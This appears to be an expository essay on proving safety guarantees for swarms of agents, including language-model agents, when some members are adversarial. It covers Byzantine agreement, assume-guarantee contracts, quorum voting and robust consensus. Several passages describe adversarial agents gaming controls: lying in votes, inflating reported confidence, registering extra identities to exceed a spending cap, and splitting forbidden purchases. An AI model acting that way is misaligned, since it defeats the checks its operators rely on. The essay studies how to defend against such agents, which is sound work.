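# Compositional verification of agent swarms with adversarial members

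## What it means to combine guarantees when some members may be adversarial

Compositional verification is a way of proving that a large system behaves as it should. Engineers prove properties of each part, then show that these properties together imply the one they want for the whole system. They do this because a system of many parts usually has far too many possible states to check all at once. An agent swarm is a population of programs or robots that each decide what to do and affect one another. This section is about when facts about single agents can support a guarantee about the whole swarm, given that an adversary may control some of the agents. Anything proved about an agent before the adversary took control of it no longer applies.

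The problem is old in distributed computing. In 1982, *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, asked how computers can agree when some of them send conflicting information to the others, and it described the computers as generals with traitors among them. The problem arises again with language-model agents, which are programs built on a large language model that can send messages, call tools and spend money. Suppose a company runs ten such agents to buy supplies, and together they must not spend more than 1,000.

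### Members, traces and properties

A member is one agent in the population, with its own identity, inputs and outputs. The population is all the members and the channels and shared state through which they affect one another. For the company, that means the ten agents, their messages, the order book and the bank account. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent language-model systems, counts a participant separately if others can address it separately, even when several participants run on the same model. By this rule, a planner and a critic that run inside one participant are a single member. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) adds that members can affect one another by changing a shared environment, without exchanging any message. For example, two purchasing agents can influence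 each other through the stock level in a warehouse, and a proof that covered only messages would miss this.

A trace is the record of one complete run. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) models a trace as an infinite sequence of states, each produced from the one before by a single indivisible step. If a run stops, its last state repeats forever. A property is a set of acceptable sequences, and a program has the property when every sequence it can produce is in the set.

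A safety property requires that something bad never happens, for instance that the agents never spend more than 1,000. Alpern and Schneider define it as a property for which every violating trace has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. Once the agents have spent 1,001, no later action can undo the violation. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for instance that every approved order eventually gets its payment. Alpern and Schneider's condition for liveness is that every finite beginning has at least one acceptable continuation. An order still unpaid after a year may be paid the next day, so no finite record can show that the property has been violated.

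Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "The agents buy everything on the list without exceeding 1,000" combines a spending limit, which is a safety property, with an eventual purchase, which is a liveness property. A safety proof shows that each step preserves some condition, while a liveness proof shows that some quantity keeps falling and cannot do so forever. A few requirements, including secrecy, are called hyperproperties because they concern the set of all possible traces and cannot be established from any single trace.

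### The guarantee stated formally

Write N for the set of all n members, P for the property, and f for the fault bound, the largest number of adversarial members for which anyone claims the guarantee. The target is then:

*For every set F ⊆ N with |F| ≤ f, and every behaviour B of F: Traces( Honest(N∖F) ∥ B ) ⊆ P.*

Honest(N∖F) stands for the members outside F, each running its prescribed program, and ∥ means running together. The formula means that every possible run is acceptable, whichever members the adversary takes, up to f of them, and whatever it makes them do. The designer must write the honest members' program without knowing F, and the adversary makes its choices afterwards, knowing that program.

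With f = 0 the formula reduces to ordinary verification of a population in which every member follows the rules. With ten members and f = 3, a computer could check the 176 possible sets F one at a time. But the adversarial members could behave in too many ways to enumerate, so a proof has to cover all of their possible behaviours at once.

Lamport and colleagues made the same demand, that the algorithm must work "regardless of what the traitors do", and a member that may do anything has been called Byzantine ever since. Programming language theory has a closely related requirement. *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (Abate, Blanco and colleagues, 2018) considers a piece of a program linked with arbitrary hostile code. The piece "robustly satisfies" a property if every trace of the combined program satisfies it, whatever the hostile code is. Worst-case membership also lets the adversary choose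 which parts of the system are hostile.

Abate and colleagues also point out that a trace includes the hostile part's actions, so hostile code could violate almost any safety property just by doing the bad thing itself. They describe two solutions. Designers can confine the hostile code so that it cannot produce the bad event, or they can record which part caused each event and count only what the honest part does. The second solution gives a weaker guarantee that hostile code cannot trick the honest part into making a dangerous call, though the hostile code may still make that call directly.

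Reliability engineers usually ask instead how likely a system is to work if each member fails at random with probability p. *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!* (Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) calculates this for Raft, a widely used protocol that keeps copies of a record identical across several servers while a majority of them are running. If each of three servers fails independently with probability 1%, the chance of losing the majority is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003, so Raft is 99.97% reliable. The company can't use this figure to assess the risk from an adversary able to take over two servers, because such an adversary will do so. Similarly, if each of the ten purchasing agents goes wrong independently with probability 1%, all ten behave in about 90% of runs. Under worst-case membership with f = 1, that figure is no reassurance, because the guarantee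 must also hold when any one agent is adversarial.

Frank and colleagues use their sum to criticise the fault bound itself. They argue that any number of servers can fail, so if a protocol's guarantees hold only up to f failures, they are probabilistic in practice, and engineers should state the probability. This is a fair complaint about where f comes from, because a worst-case theorem applies only if at most f members are adversarial, and somebody still has to argue that this is true. Data centres can estimate failure rates for disks and processors from their records, but past frequencies are a much poorer guide to an attacker who studies the system before choosing a target. The sum also assumes that failures are independent, although Frank and colleagues themselves report that faults often come in clusters.

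### What the adversary may choose

In the usual model, the adversary can take over any members it chooses, up to f of them. *Byzantine-Resilient Population Protocols* (2021) assumes that it knows the algorithm from the start and fully controls the states of members once it has taken them over. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a local bound, under which each member outside the bad set has at most a given number F of bad neighbours in the communication network. A large, sparse network can then contain many bad members as long as they are spread out.

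Lee and colleagues count both adversarial agents and faulty agents, which follow the protocol but give wrong answers, against this bound. Other agents cannot tell the two kinds apart. In experiments with seven agents, they set the bound at three, since one agent was adversarial and two others ran on weaker models prone to error.

It matters when the adversary chooses which members to corrupt. A static adversary chooses them before the run, while an adaptive adversary corrupts members during the run, using what it has seen so far. *Adaptively Secure Multi-party Computation* (Canetti, Feige and colleagues, 1996) gives an example in which this difference decides whether a secret is safe. A dealer wants to protect a secret among n members, of whom the adversary may corrupt t. The dealer picks a random committee of √t members, splits the secret among them so that nobody can recover it without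 every piece, and publishes their names. With n = 100 and t = 25, the committee has five members. A static adversary's 25 members include the whole committee in about one run in 1,400, and this chance falls quickly as the population grows. An adaptive adversary can corrupt the five members named and get the secret every time. The thesis *Multi-party Quantum Computation* describes the same danger for any group that elects a few members to decide something, since the adversary can wait for the result and then corrupt the winners.

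Even without committees, a protocol can be secure against a static adversary, which chooses its members beforehand, but not against an adaptive one, which chooses them during the run. In 2001 Canetti, Damgaard and colleagues showed this with a three-party example in *On adaptive vs. non-adaptive security of multiparty protocols*. A sender passes one bit to a first receiver and then another bit to a second. The adversary corrupts the first receiver and reads its bit. If the bit is 1, it corrupts the sender in time to replace the second bit with 0; otherwise it stops. If a trusted intermediary had collected both bits before delivering either, the adversary would have learned the first too late to change the second. The protocol is therefore not secure against adaptive adversaries under the definition they use, though it is secure against static ones. They found that the difference disappears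 under another definition, which makes all parties commit to their inputs before the adversary can learn any output. They consider the adaptive model more realistic, since hackers, viruses and insiders break in midway, but proofs are considerably easier in the static model. Anyone who relies on a theorem of this kind should check which model it assumes.

An adaptive adversary normally keeps the members it has taken, so f limits the total over a run. A mobile adversary can release some members and take others. *Synchrony/Asynchrony vs. Stationary/Mobile?* (2023) allows for one that corrupts every processor at some point, so a bound can only limit how many are bad at the same time. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) warns that malicious prompts can spread between language-model agents and raise the share of compromised members during a run.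 The survey concludes that the classical guarantees do not apply to such agents, partly because their outputs are random and their reasoning is opaque. That reason applies only to the honest members, whose program the proof must describe, because the formula already allows adversarial members any behaviour.

During the run, an adversarial member may send anything over its own channels, including "attack" to one peer and "retreat" to another. It may also wait to read the honest members' messages in each round before sending its own, as does the "rushing" adversary tested in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026). A protocol that doesn't account for all of these behaviors can fail badly. Lee and colleagues tested an earlier method in which agents weigh one another's answers by the confidence each sender reports, with one adversarial agent that always reported full confidence.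 On 30 commonsense questions, with every agent connected to every other, accuracy fell from 69.0% before the agents exchanged answers to 14.3% afterwards.

In the formula, B is one joint behaviour of the whole set F, so adversarial members may pool what they know and follow a single plan. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe this as the normal assumption in cybersecurity, where defenders treat all compromised machines as controlled by one powerful adversary. They add that among AI agents the coalition may grow as it wins over or compromises others. A guarantee against colluding members also covers members that act alone, but a guarantee that assumes they act alone may fail if they collude.

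The adversary does not control every part of the system. Lamport and colleagues assume that every message arrives as sent, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that the receiver can detect a missing message. A traitor therefore cannot tamper with messages between two loyal generals. Yang and colleagues distinguish an adversary who controls participants from one who controls infrastructure such as the router, the coordinator or the shared memory. Worst-case membership covers only control of participants, and a proof assumes that whatever it classes as infrastructure is sound.

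### Ten purchasing agents

Each of the company's ten agents promises to spend at most 100. If all are honest, they spend at most 10 × 100 = 1,000 in total, whatever order they buy in. This limit comes from adding the ten individual limits, so nobody has to examine the agents together.

If one agent is adversarial and each limit exists only as a rule in the agent's own program, the nine honest agents still spend at most 900. But the tenth is not running that program, and it has access to the account, so it can spend 101 or 100,000. Stricter limits on the others would not help, because the tenth can exceed 1,000 even if they spend nothing. The weaker kind of guarantee that Abate and colleagues describe still holds, since the honest agents together never spend more than 900, but it is of little use to the company because it does not limit what the tenth agent spends.

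Suppose instead that every payment must pass through a gateway, which keeps a running total for each identity and blocks any payment that would take the total above 100. The sum is again at most 1,000, but this proof doesn't assume that any agent is honest, so it holds even with f = 10. The proof does require that the gateway be the only route to the money and that it handle requests one at a time, since otherwise two simultaneous payments of 60 could both pass the check. The gateway can only block payments, so it cannot make an idle agent pay a bill. *Robustly Safe Compilation or, Efficient, Provably Secure Compilation* (2018) models a monitor that can refuse to let a run continue, and cites an argument by Schneider that every property expressible in this way is a safety property.

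The cap applies to each identity, but the company was counting agents. If an agent can register new identities at the gateway, k of them raise the possible total to 1,000 + 100k, so even one is enough to break the guarantee. Capping the total at 1,000, regardless of who is spending, restores the safety property for any number of identities. However, it sacrifices liveness, because an adversarial agent that arrives first can use up the whole budget, so that the honest agents' approved orders are never paid.

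Researchers hold four views on how to deal with the tenth agent. Some think guarantees combine through contracts, so that the ten limits add up to 1,000, provided that each agent's guarantee depends only on assumptions about its surroundings that an adversarial member cannot break. Others think guarantees survive while adversaries are few. They would have the ten agents vote on every payment, because classical agreement protocols work when more than two-thirds of the members are honest and so tolerate three bad agents in ten. A third group argues that safe agents do not make a safe population, because ten agents that each stay under 100 can still buy something the company forbids by splitting the purchase into ten innocent-looking parts. A fourth group thinks guarantees should come from controls outside the agents, which means proving the gateway correct and assuming nothing about the agents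 behind it.

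## The view that guarantees combine through contracts

The ten spending limits added up to 1,000 without any agent having to rely on another. But many useful guarantees are conditional. Suppose one agent buys goods and another buys packaging for them. The packaging agent can promise a small bill only if the goods agent places small orders. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) says that guarantees about components are generally conditional, because any component will misbehave if its environment is hostile enough. For example, a circuit that expects a 0 or a 1 on each input wire may output nonsense if the voltage on one wire is halfway between the two.

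A contract pairs an assumption about a member's surroundings with a guarantee that the member keeps while the assumption holds. Engineers check each member against its own contract, then use logic to check that the contracts fit together.

The idea is over forty years old. In *Proofs of Networks of Processes*, Misra and Chandy (1981) specified each process in a message-passing network by a pair of assertions, much as programmers specify a procedure by what must be true before and after it runs. Jones developed the assumption/guarantee form for parallel programs in 1983. Abadi and Lamport later gave it general proof rules, and they credit Misra and Chandy with the first theorem they know of for members whose assumptions depend on each other.

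### When two members rely on each other

Call the members A and B, and their guarantees G_A and G_B. The simple rule has no circle in it:

*If A keeps G_A in any surroundings, and B keeps G_B provided that G_A holds, then A and B together keep both.*

In many systems the dependence runs both ways, and engineers would like to use a circular rule:

*If A keeps G_A provided that G_B holds, and B keeps G_B provided that G_A holds, then A and B together keep both.*

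This reasoning is circular. Abadi and Plotkin (1993), in *A Logical View of Composition*, state a rule of this form and note that it is unsound in general but sound for safety properties under some further conditions. Abadi and Lamport show the difference with two small programs. One repeatedly copies the variable d into c, the other repeatedly copies c into d, and both variables start at 0. If the guarantees are "c is always 0" and "d is always 0", the circular rule correctly concludes that both hold. If they are "c is eventually 1" and "d is eventually 1", each program still meets its guarantee provided the other does, but when the two run together both variables stay at 0 forever.

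The rule works for safety because a safety violation happens at a definite moment, so one can ask who was first. Abadi and Lamport require each guarantee to outlast its assumption by one step. For every n, if the assumption has held for the first n states of the trace, the guarantee must hold for the first n + 1. The proof is then an induction:

1. Before the run starts, nobody has violated anything, so both guarantees hold in the first state.
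2. Suppose both guarantees have held for the first n states. Each member's assumption is the other's guarantee, so both assumptions have held for n states too.
3. Each guarantee therefore holds for n + 1 states, and the argument repeats for every n.

Because both guarantees are safety properties, they then hold forever. The extra step is essential because, if each guarantee only had to last as long as the other, both members could fail at the same instant without either breaking its contract.

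The induction does not prove liveness. Suppose a buying agent sends an order only after it receives a quote, and a selling agent sends a quote only after it receives an order. Each keeps its contract, which is to send eventually if the other eventually sends, but together they wait forever. Neither violates its guarantee at any particular step, so there is no first violation for the induction to rule out. The designer has to break the circle, for instance by making the seller send a quote without waiting for an order. *Proving safety and liveness of communicating processes with examples* (Misra, Chandy and Smith, 1982) therefore proves safety by induction on the number of messages sent, and liveness by arguments like those that show a program terminates.

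### Combining and replacing contracts

Abadi and Lamport's Composition Theorem extends the circular rule to n members. Let member i have assumption E_i and guarantee M_i, and let E and M be the assumption and guarantee wanted for the whole population. The theorem mainly requires that E and the safety parts of all the M_i together imply every E_i, and that E and all the M_i together imply M. The safety part of M must also hold one step longer than E. Guarantees may include liveness, but in practice the assumptions have to be safety properties, for the reason shown by the buyer and seller example.

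Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) built a general model of contracts for engineers who assemble embedded systems from separately designed components. In the usual set notation, a contract is a pair (A, G) of sets of traces, where G also includes every trace outside A, because a member owes nothing once its assumption fails. Two contracts combine as follows:

*G = G₁ ∩ G₂ and A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ not(G₁ ∩ G₂).*

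The combined guarantee is that both members' guarantees hold. Under the formula for A, the outside world must supply everything the two members assume, except what they already supply to each other.

Suppose the goods agent and the packaging agent share an account that holds 90. The goods agent buys ten units and assumes a unit price of at most 6, so it guarantees to spend at most 60. Packaging costs half as much as the goods, so the packaging agent assumes that the goods agent spends at most 60 and guarantees to spend at most 30 itself. If the price is at most 6, the goods agent's guarantee discharges the packaging agent's assumption. On every trace the two agents can produce, the combined assumption therefore reduces to the price limit, and the combined guarantee is that they spend at most 60 + 30 = 90, which the account covers.

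Contracts also show when one member can safely replace another. A contract (A′, G′) refines (A, G) when *A ⊆ A′ and G′ ⊆ G*, meaning it assumes no more and guarantees no less. A new goods agent that spends at most 50 at any price up to 8 refines the old one, so the company can install it without rechecking the packaging agent. An agent that spends at most 40 but needs a price below 5 does not refine the old one, despite its lower limit, because it guarantees nothing at a price of 6.

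These set formulas alone do not justify circular reasoning. If two members each assume exactly what the other guarantees, the combined G still contains traces on which both guarantees fail. Excluding those traces requires the one-step rule.

### What the method saves

If each of ten agents has 1,000 internal states, the population has up to 1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰ joint states. With contracts, a checker can check each agent separately, covering its 1,000 states plus the states needed to represent its assumption. The saving depends on each assumption needing few states.

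Abadi and Lamport give an example in which proving one process correct requires assuming very little about the other. Two processes compute the greatest common divisor of 233,344 and 233,577,899. Each holds one number and subtracts the other's number from its own whenever its own is larger. In a more realistic version, a process first copies the other's number and subtracts the copy a moment later, which goes wrong if the other's number changes in between. To prove the first process correct, one only needs to know that the second doesn't change its number while the first process's number is larger.

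Not every system splits so neatly. By 1995 Abadi and Lamport had applied the Composition Theorem only to toy examples, though a related theorem for splitting up a known system was being used on a multiplier circuit, where it let an automatic checker do part of the work. Lamport became a sceptic and subtitled his *Composition* "A Way to Make Proofs Harder". One of its sections discusses when a decomposition theorem is worth the bother. Namjoshi and Trefler's *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* showed that several circular rules are sound but incomplete, so they cannot derive some true properties of a composed system, and supplied a circular rule that is complete. Abadi and Lamport attach little importance to completeness. They think decomposition helps only when each part works under a simple assumption, and that no theorem can simplify a complicated one.

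### Proofs about swarms

Di Stefano and Lang, in *Compositional Verification of Stigmergic Collective Systems*, verified small swarms whose members coordinate through a shared environment, as ants do through scent trails. The agents communicate only by writing values to shared variables. Each value spreads with a timestamp, and newer values replace older ones.

Di Stefano and Lang's method is compositional but uses no hand-written contracts. Software builds a separate model of each agent's possible states, reduces each model to a smaller equivalent one, combines the reduced models and checks the property on the result. An agent considered alone might receive any value, which would make its model enormous, so Di Stefano and Lang compute in advance which values the agents' programs could write and ignore the rest. This works like an automatically generated assumption about the other members.

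They proved all the properties below, assuming a fair schedule, and compared the time this took with that of a method that builds the whole system at once.

| System | Members | Property | Whole system | Agent by agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader election | 5 | All eventually choose member 0 | 10 s | 34 s |
| Leader election | 6 | Same | 77 s | 104 s |
| Leader election | 7 | Same | 1,901 s | 374 s |
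| Flocking on a 5 × 5 grid | 3 | All eventually move the same way | 4,787 s | 4,071 s |
| Flocking, acting in fixed turns | 3 | Same | 1,875 s | 4,461 s |
| Spacing out along a line, in fixed turns | 3 | All eventually at least 2 apart | 1,670 s | 2,511 s |
| Two-phase commit | 3 | Transactions commit infinitely often | 9 s | 67 s |
| Two-phase commit | 4 | Same | 500 s | 233 s |

The compositional method was slower in five of the eight cases, but its running time grows more slowly as members are added. Going from six to seven members multiplied the time for leader election by about 25 with the older method and by 3.6 with the compositional one. Still, seven is a small swarm, and each result covers one fixed size, so the proof for seven members does not extend to eight. *Verifying Behaviour of Swarms of Autonomous Cyber Physical Systems* (O'Halloran, Tudor and Simmonds, 2019) follows a similar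 order for large swarms of simple robots and small swarms of autonomous sea vessels, verifying the individual designs first and then the swarm properties of the composed specifications.

A case study from Virginia Tech is closer to the textbook theory. *On Using Composability Tools for Reliability Analysis of Unmanned Multi-Aircraft Systems* (Muniraj, Abou Jaoude and Farhood, 2020) describes two small unmanned aircraft, the defenders, designed to shadow an intruding one for six seconds while they deploy countermeasures. At least one defender must always be within 35 m of the intruder, and both must stay at least 4 m from the intruder and from each other.

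Each defender has a motion planner that computes a moving target point and a controller that steers the aircraft towards it. Muniraj and colleagues proved by geometry that one defender's target point is always about 20 m from the intruder, the other's is never nearer than 19.65 m, and the two points are always 32 m apart. They could not prove how closely a real aircraft follows its point in wind and turbulence, because the available mathematical tools gave bounds too loose to use. Instead, they ran Monte Carlo simulations and took 14 m as the largest error.

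These figures are enough for the whole requirement. A defender with the nearer point is at most about 20 + 14 = 34 m from the intruder, and no defender is ever closer to the intruder than 19.65 − 14 = 5.65 m. The two defenders are never closer to each other than 32 − 2 × 14 = 4 m. Muniraj and colleagues joined the parts using Abadi and Lamport's theorem for splitting up a known system, including its one-step condition. Physically, this condition means that a defender senses the intruder's position one time step late, so bad behaviour by the intruder cannot break the defender's guarantee in the same instant.

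With contracts, the study only had to simulate one aircraft following a point, not every combination of two aircraft and an intruder. But the guarantee is fragile, because the calculated separation between the defenders is exactly the required 4 m and depends on a tracking error estimated from simulations. If both aircraft can stray 14.5 m, the argument no longer rules out a breach.

### When one member breaks its contract

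All these proofs assume that every member keeps its contract, which worst-case membership does not allow. The Composition Theorem takes all n contracts as premises, so if one member breaks its contract, the theorem no longer supports any conclusion that relied on that contract.

The damage can pass through honest members. If the goods agent is adversarial and spends 500, the packaging agent still follows its program and buys packaging for 250. This makes the overdraft worse but does not break the packaging agent's contract, because the contract's assumption was false. The slides *A Science of CPS Robustness* state that once an assumption fails, nothing follows about the guarantee. *Robust computation tree logic* (Nayak, Neider and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with a logic in which small violations of an assumption lead only to small violations of the guarantee. This logic suits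 sensor noise and bad weather better than an adversary, which has no reason to keep its violations small.

The two swarm studies have the same weakness. In Di Stefano and Lang's election, members are numbered from 0 and the lowest number wins. An adversarial member could write −1. Every honest member would accept the newer value, none could answer with a lower number, and the swarm would settle on a leader that does not exist. The proof does not cover this case because no honest program writes −1, so the advance calculation discards that value. In the aircraft study, the defenders exchange starting points once, and then each calculates where the other's target point should be. A defender that left its planned course could fly into its partner. The intruder is hostile, but the proof limits its speed, acceleration and turning circle using figures from a database of small-aircraft flights.

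The one-step rule still helps investigators assign blame, though the money may be gone by the time they do. An honest member keeps its guarantee until after its assumption has failed, so if the assumptions are only about other members, the first broken guarantee in any run belongs to a dishonest one.

### Guarantees that hold in every environment

One fix is to drop the assumptions and require each member to keep its guarantee whatever the others do. Abate and colleagues require the same of a program linked with hostile code, and *Robust Satisfaction* (Kupferman and Vardi, 1999) studies how to check this requirement when the environment may be any other system. The honest members' guarantees then hold even if all the others are adversarial, and the reasoning isn't circular because no guarantee depends on another.

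Module checking, which Kupferman and Vardi introduced in 1996, checks whether a property holds however the environment blocks some of a machine's moves. Their example is a cash machine that waits for a customer to choose a deposit or a withdrawal, then takes in or pays out money. The property is that the machine can always take in money at some later point. An ordinary check treats the machine as a closed system, finds a path to a deposit, and reports success. But if every customer only withdraws, the machine never takes in anything, so module checking finds that the property fails. Jamroga and Murano, in *Module Checking for Uncertain Agents*, study the same problem for agents with imperfect information.

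An environment can make unpredictable choices as well as block moves. Kupferman and Vardi consider the property that either every first step leaves a deposit possible or every first step leaves a withdrawal possible. The cash machine passes module checking for this property. It fails if the environment can choose at the start between a line of customers who only deposit and a line who only withdraw, because one first step then rules out withdrawals and the other rules out deposits. Robust satisfaction also covers such environments.

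The difficulty of checking robust satisfaction depends on the property. For properties that can be judged one trace at a time, such as a spending limit, robust satisfaction is the same as ordinary satisfaction with the inputs left free, so it is no harder to check. For properties about what remains possible, such as the cash machine's, Kupferman and Vardi proved that the problem is complete for exponential time in the common logic CTL and for doubly exponential time in the more expressive CTL*. They call this kind of verification "rather intractable". Secrecy is a hyperproperty and needs separate treatment.

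The main drawback of requiring a spending limit to hold in every environment is that members can promise less. The packaging agent could guarantee to spend at most 30 in every environment, but it would have to refuse packaging for large orders, including honest ones. Some components cannot guarantee even that much. Abadi and Lamport describe a queue that passes on values and relies on its neighbours to follow a signalling protocol. They judge that a specification without this assumption would be difficult or impossible to implement, because real hardware can enter unstable states when its inputs change at the wrong moment. Predicting what a language-model agent will do in every environment is even harder, because its environment includes any text that anyone might send it.

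### Assuming that most members keep their contracts

The other repair weakens each member's assumption that all the others behave. Each member now assumes only that at least n − f members, itself included, keep their contracts, without assuming which ones.

The induction still works. Suppose all the honest members have kept their guarantees for the first k steps. There are at least n − f of them, so the assumption has held for k steps, and every honest member keeps its guarantee for one more step, whatever the adversarial members do. The assumption that some set of n − f members has kept its guarantees is also still a safety property if each guarantee is one, because there are only finitely many such sets.

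Each member becomes harder to design, because its guarantee must now hold whichever members are bad. Suppose there are ten members, at most three of them bad (f = 3), and an agent must never pay more than the highest price reported by an honest member. It can collect ten reports, discard the three highest and the three lowest, and use any of the remaining four. At least four reports, including the one it uses, are at least that high. At most three of those are false, so at least one honest member reported that price or a higher one.

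This takes at least 2f + 1 reports of the same fact, seven in this case, whereas a trusting agent would need one. The extra reports are not always available. If only the goods agent knows what it has ordered, nine honest agents can't help the packaging agent check the figure. Also, no contract establishes the fault bound f.

Even if every honest member can keep such a contract, the guarantees of any n − f members must be enough to ensure the property wanted for the population, whatever the rest do. The company's limit of 1,000 still fails this test as long as each agent has its own access to the account. A rule that every payment needs seven approvals passes if honest agents approve only suppliers on the company's list, because three adversarial agents would need four honest ones to approve a payment to anyone else.

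## The view that guarantees hold while adversarial members are few

Since around 1980, designers of fault-tolerant systems have accepted that some members will break every promise. They assume that there are at most f such members and write the honest members' program so that it succeeds whichever members those are. With f = 3, for example, an agent can discard the three highest and three lowest price reports without needing to know which reports are false. For many tasks, designers have also proved exactly how large f can be.

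The central task is agreement. When the ten purchasing agents vote on a payment, all the honest agents must reach the same result, even if an adversarial agent tells some of them that it votes yes and tells others that it votes no.

### Three generals and one traitor

Lamport, Shostak and Pease described a commander who orders several lieutenants to attack or retreat. They required all loyal lieutenants to carry out the same order, which must be the commander's if the commander is loyal.

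With three generals, one of them a traitor, no program can meet these conditions if a lieutenant can lie about what the commander said. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders lieutenants A and B to attack, but B is a traitor and tells A the order was to retreat. A has to attack, because the commander is loyal.

Now suppose the commander is the traitor, and orders A to attack and B to retreat. B truthfully tells A that its order was to retreat. A has received the same messages as before, so it attacks again. B has an order to retreat and a report from A of an order to attack, so by the same argument it retreats. The two loyal lieutenants have then done different things. More rounds of messages would not help, because the traitor can repeat the same claims in every round.

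The result extends to larger groups. Suppose some method worked for six generals with two traitors. Three generals could then use it by each playing two of the six. One traitor among the three would control two of the six, which the method tolerates, so the three would reach agreement. But three generals cannot reach agreement when one is a traitor, so no such method exists. The same argument rules out any group of 3f generals with f traitors, so agreement with unsigned messages needs n ≥ 3f + 1.

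Four generals, a commander and three lieutenants, can tolerate one traitor. Each lieutenant tells the others what order it received, then follows the majority of the three orders it knows of. If the commander is the traitor and orders two lieutenants to attack and one to retreat, all three learn of the same three orders and attack. If a lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant has two true reports and one false one, so it follows the commander's order.

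For larger f, Lamport and colleagues repeat the relaying for f + 1 rounds, which can take (n − 1)(n − 2)…(n − f − 1) messages. With ten purchasing agents and f = 3, one decision can take 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 3,024 messages, though later protocols need far fewer.

### Quorums among seven agents

Practical systems usually decide by quorum. A proposal passes once q members have voted for it, and an honest member never votes for two conflicting proposals. The choice of q has to satisfy two conditions:

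1. If f members stay silent, the rest must still be able to pass a proposal, so q ≤ n − f.
2. Two conflicting proposals must never both pass. Any two groups of q members share at least 2q − n members. If 2q − n > f, at least one shared member is honest and voted for only one of the proposals.

Both conditions can hold only if n > 3f, which is the generals' bound again. The table applies them to seven agents.

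| Votes needed | Smallest overlap | With two adversaries | With three adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | Conflicting proposals can pass | Conflicting proposals can pass |
| 5 | 3 | Safe, and silence cannot block it | Conflicting proposals can pass, and silence can block it |
| 6 | 5 | Safe, but silence can block it | Safe, but silence can block it |

Five votes is the right number with two adversaries, but no number works with three. If the company requires five votes, three adversaries can vote for both of two conflicting payments while the four honest agents split two and two, giving each payment five votes. A company that would rather miss a purchase than pay twice could require six votes. This prevents conflicting payments even with four adversaries, but it lets any two silent agents stop all purchasing. The arithmetic also depends on the company knowing n and on nobody being able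 to register extra voters.

Signatures remove the lie on which the three-generals argument depends. If every order carries a signature that nobody can forge, B cannot report an order to retreat unless the commander signed one. The lieutenants forward whatever they receive, so if the commander signed two different orders, both lieutenants see both, and a fixed rule such as "retreat" settles the matter. Lamport and colleagues proved that this approach copes with any number of traitors. (In a vote, where each member starts with an opinion of its own, honest members must still be in the majority for their opinion to prevail.)

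But the method requires every receiver to detect missing messages, which is possible only with a known limit on delivery time. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer proved in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988) that, without such a limit, agreement needs n ≥ 3f + 1 even with signatures. An agent cannot distinguish a silent adversary from a slow honest agent, so it must proceed with n − f votes, and the table applies as before. Two conflicting votes with the same signature prove who cheated, but the proof may come only after the company has paid twice.

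### Members that hear only their neighbours

Robots with short-range radios cannot all talk to each other directly. In *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (2013), LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues studied members that each hold a number, such as a heading or an estimated price, and adjust it round by round until the honest members' numbers converge. They assumed that each honest member has at most F adversarial neighbours, the same local bound that Lee and colleagues used for language-model agents.

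In each round, a member collects its neighbours' numbers. It discards the F highest of those above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It does the same with the lowest of those below its own. It then replaces its own number with an average of that number and the remaining ones.

Suppose F = 1, and a member whose estimate is 50 hears 48, 52 and 55 from honest members and 1,000 from an adversary. It discards 48 and 1,000 and averages 50, 52 and 55, which gives about 52.3. If the adversary sent 54 instead, the member would discard 48 and 55 and average 50, 52 and 54. The false value would then count, but it would do little harm because it lies between two honest values. By the same counting argument as for the ten price reports, any false value that survives the trimming lies between honest ones, so the honest members' estimates never leave the range in which they started.

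Honest members can stay in range without converging. For example, ten honest members might form two groups of five, with each member connected to everyone in its own group and to one member of the other. One group starts at 0 and the other at 10. With F = 1, each member receives one number that differs from its own and discards it as if it were a lie, so no member's value ever changes. This happens even though the network is well connected by the usual measure, since someone would have to remove five members to cut it in two.

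LeBlanc and colleagues therefore defined a stronger measure. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of members, at least one group contains a member with at least r neighbours outside that group. The two groups of five fail this test for r = 2. LeBlanc and colleagues proved that the trimming rule brings honest members into agreement whenever the network is (2F + 1)-robust. Five members who all hear one another form a 3-robust network, which is enough for F = 1.

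Moving robots constantly make and break links, so a designer can rarely promise this much. Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Swarm Oracle* that trimming rules may fail when a sparse swarm splits, especially if malicious robots target particular neighbourhoods. The rules also leave small differences between members' outputs, which matter when the outputs must be identical, as with an entry in an account.

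### Proofs for every population size

These arguments hold for any n, but people constructed them by hand for short algorithms. A computer could check longer algorithms, though an ordinary check covers only one population size at a time. Parameterised verification aims to cover every size at once.

Apt and Kozen (1986) proved in *Limits for Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems* that no general method can decide whether a property holds at every population size. In their proof, n members can simulate about n steps of any computer program. The property "the program has not halted" then holds at every population size exactly when the program never halts, and no method can decide that for all programs.

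John, Konnov and colleagues (2012), in *Counter Attack on Byzantine Generals*, proved a version of the undecidability result for the kind of model they use for fault-tolerant algorithms. In their proof, one member runs the program and each of the others stores at most one unit of a counter. The problem remains undecidable even if members do not communicate.

One of the two main ways around this is to find a cutoff. Kouvaros, Lomuscio and Pirovano, in *Symbolic Synthesis of Fault-Tolerance Ratios in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, define a cutoff as a number c such that any property (in the logic they use) that holds for c members also holds for every larger population. If the cutoff is four, checking populations of one to four settles the question. But some systems have no cutoff, and a search for one can fail.

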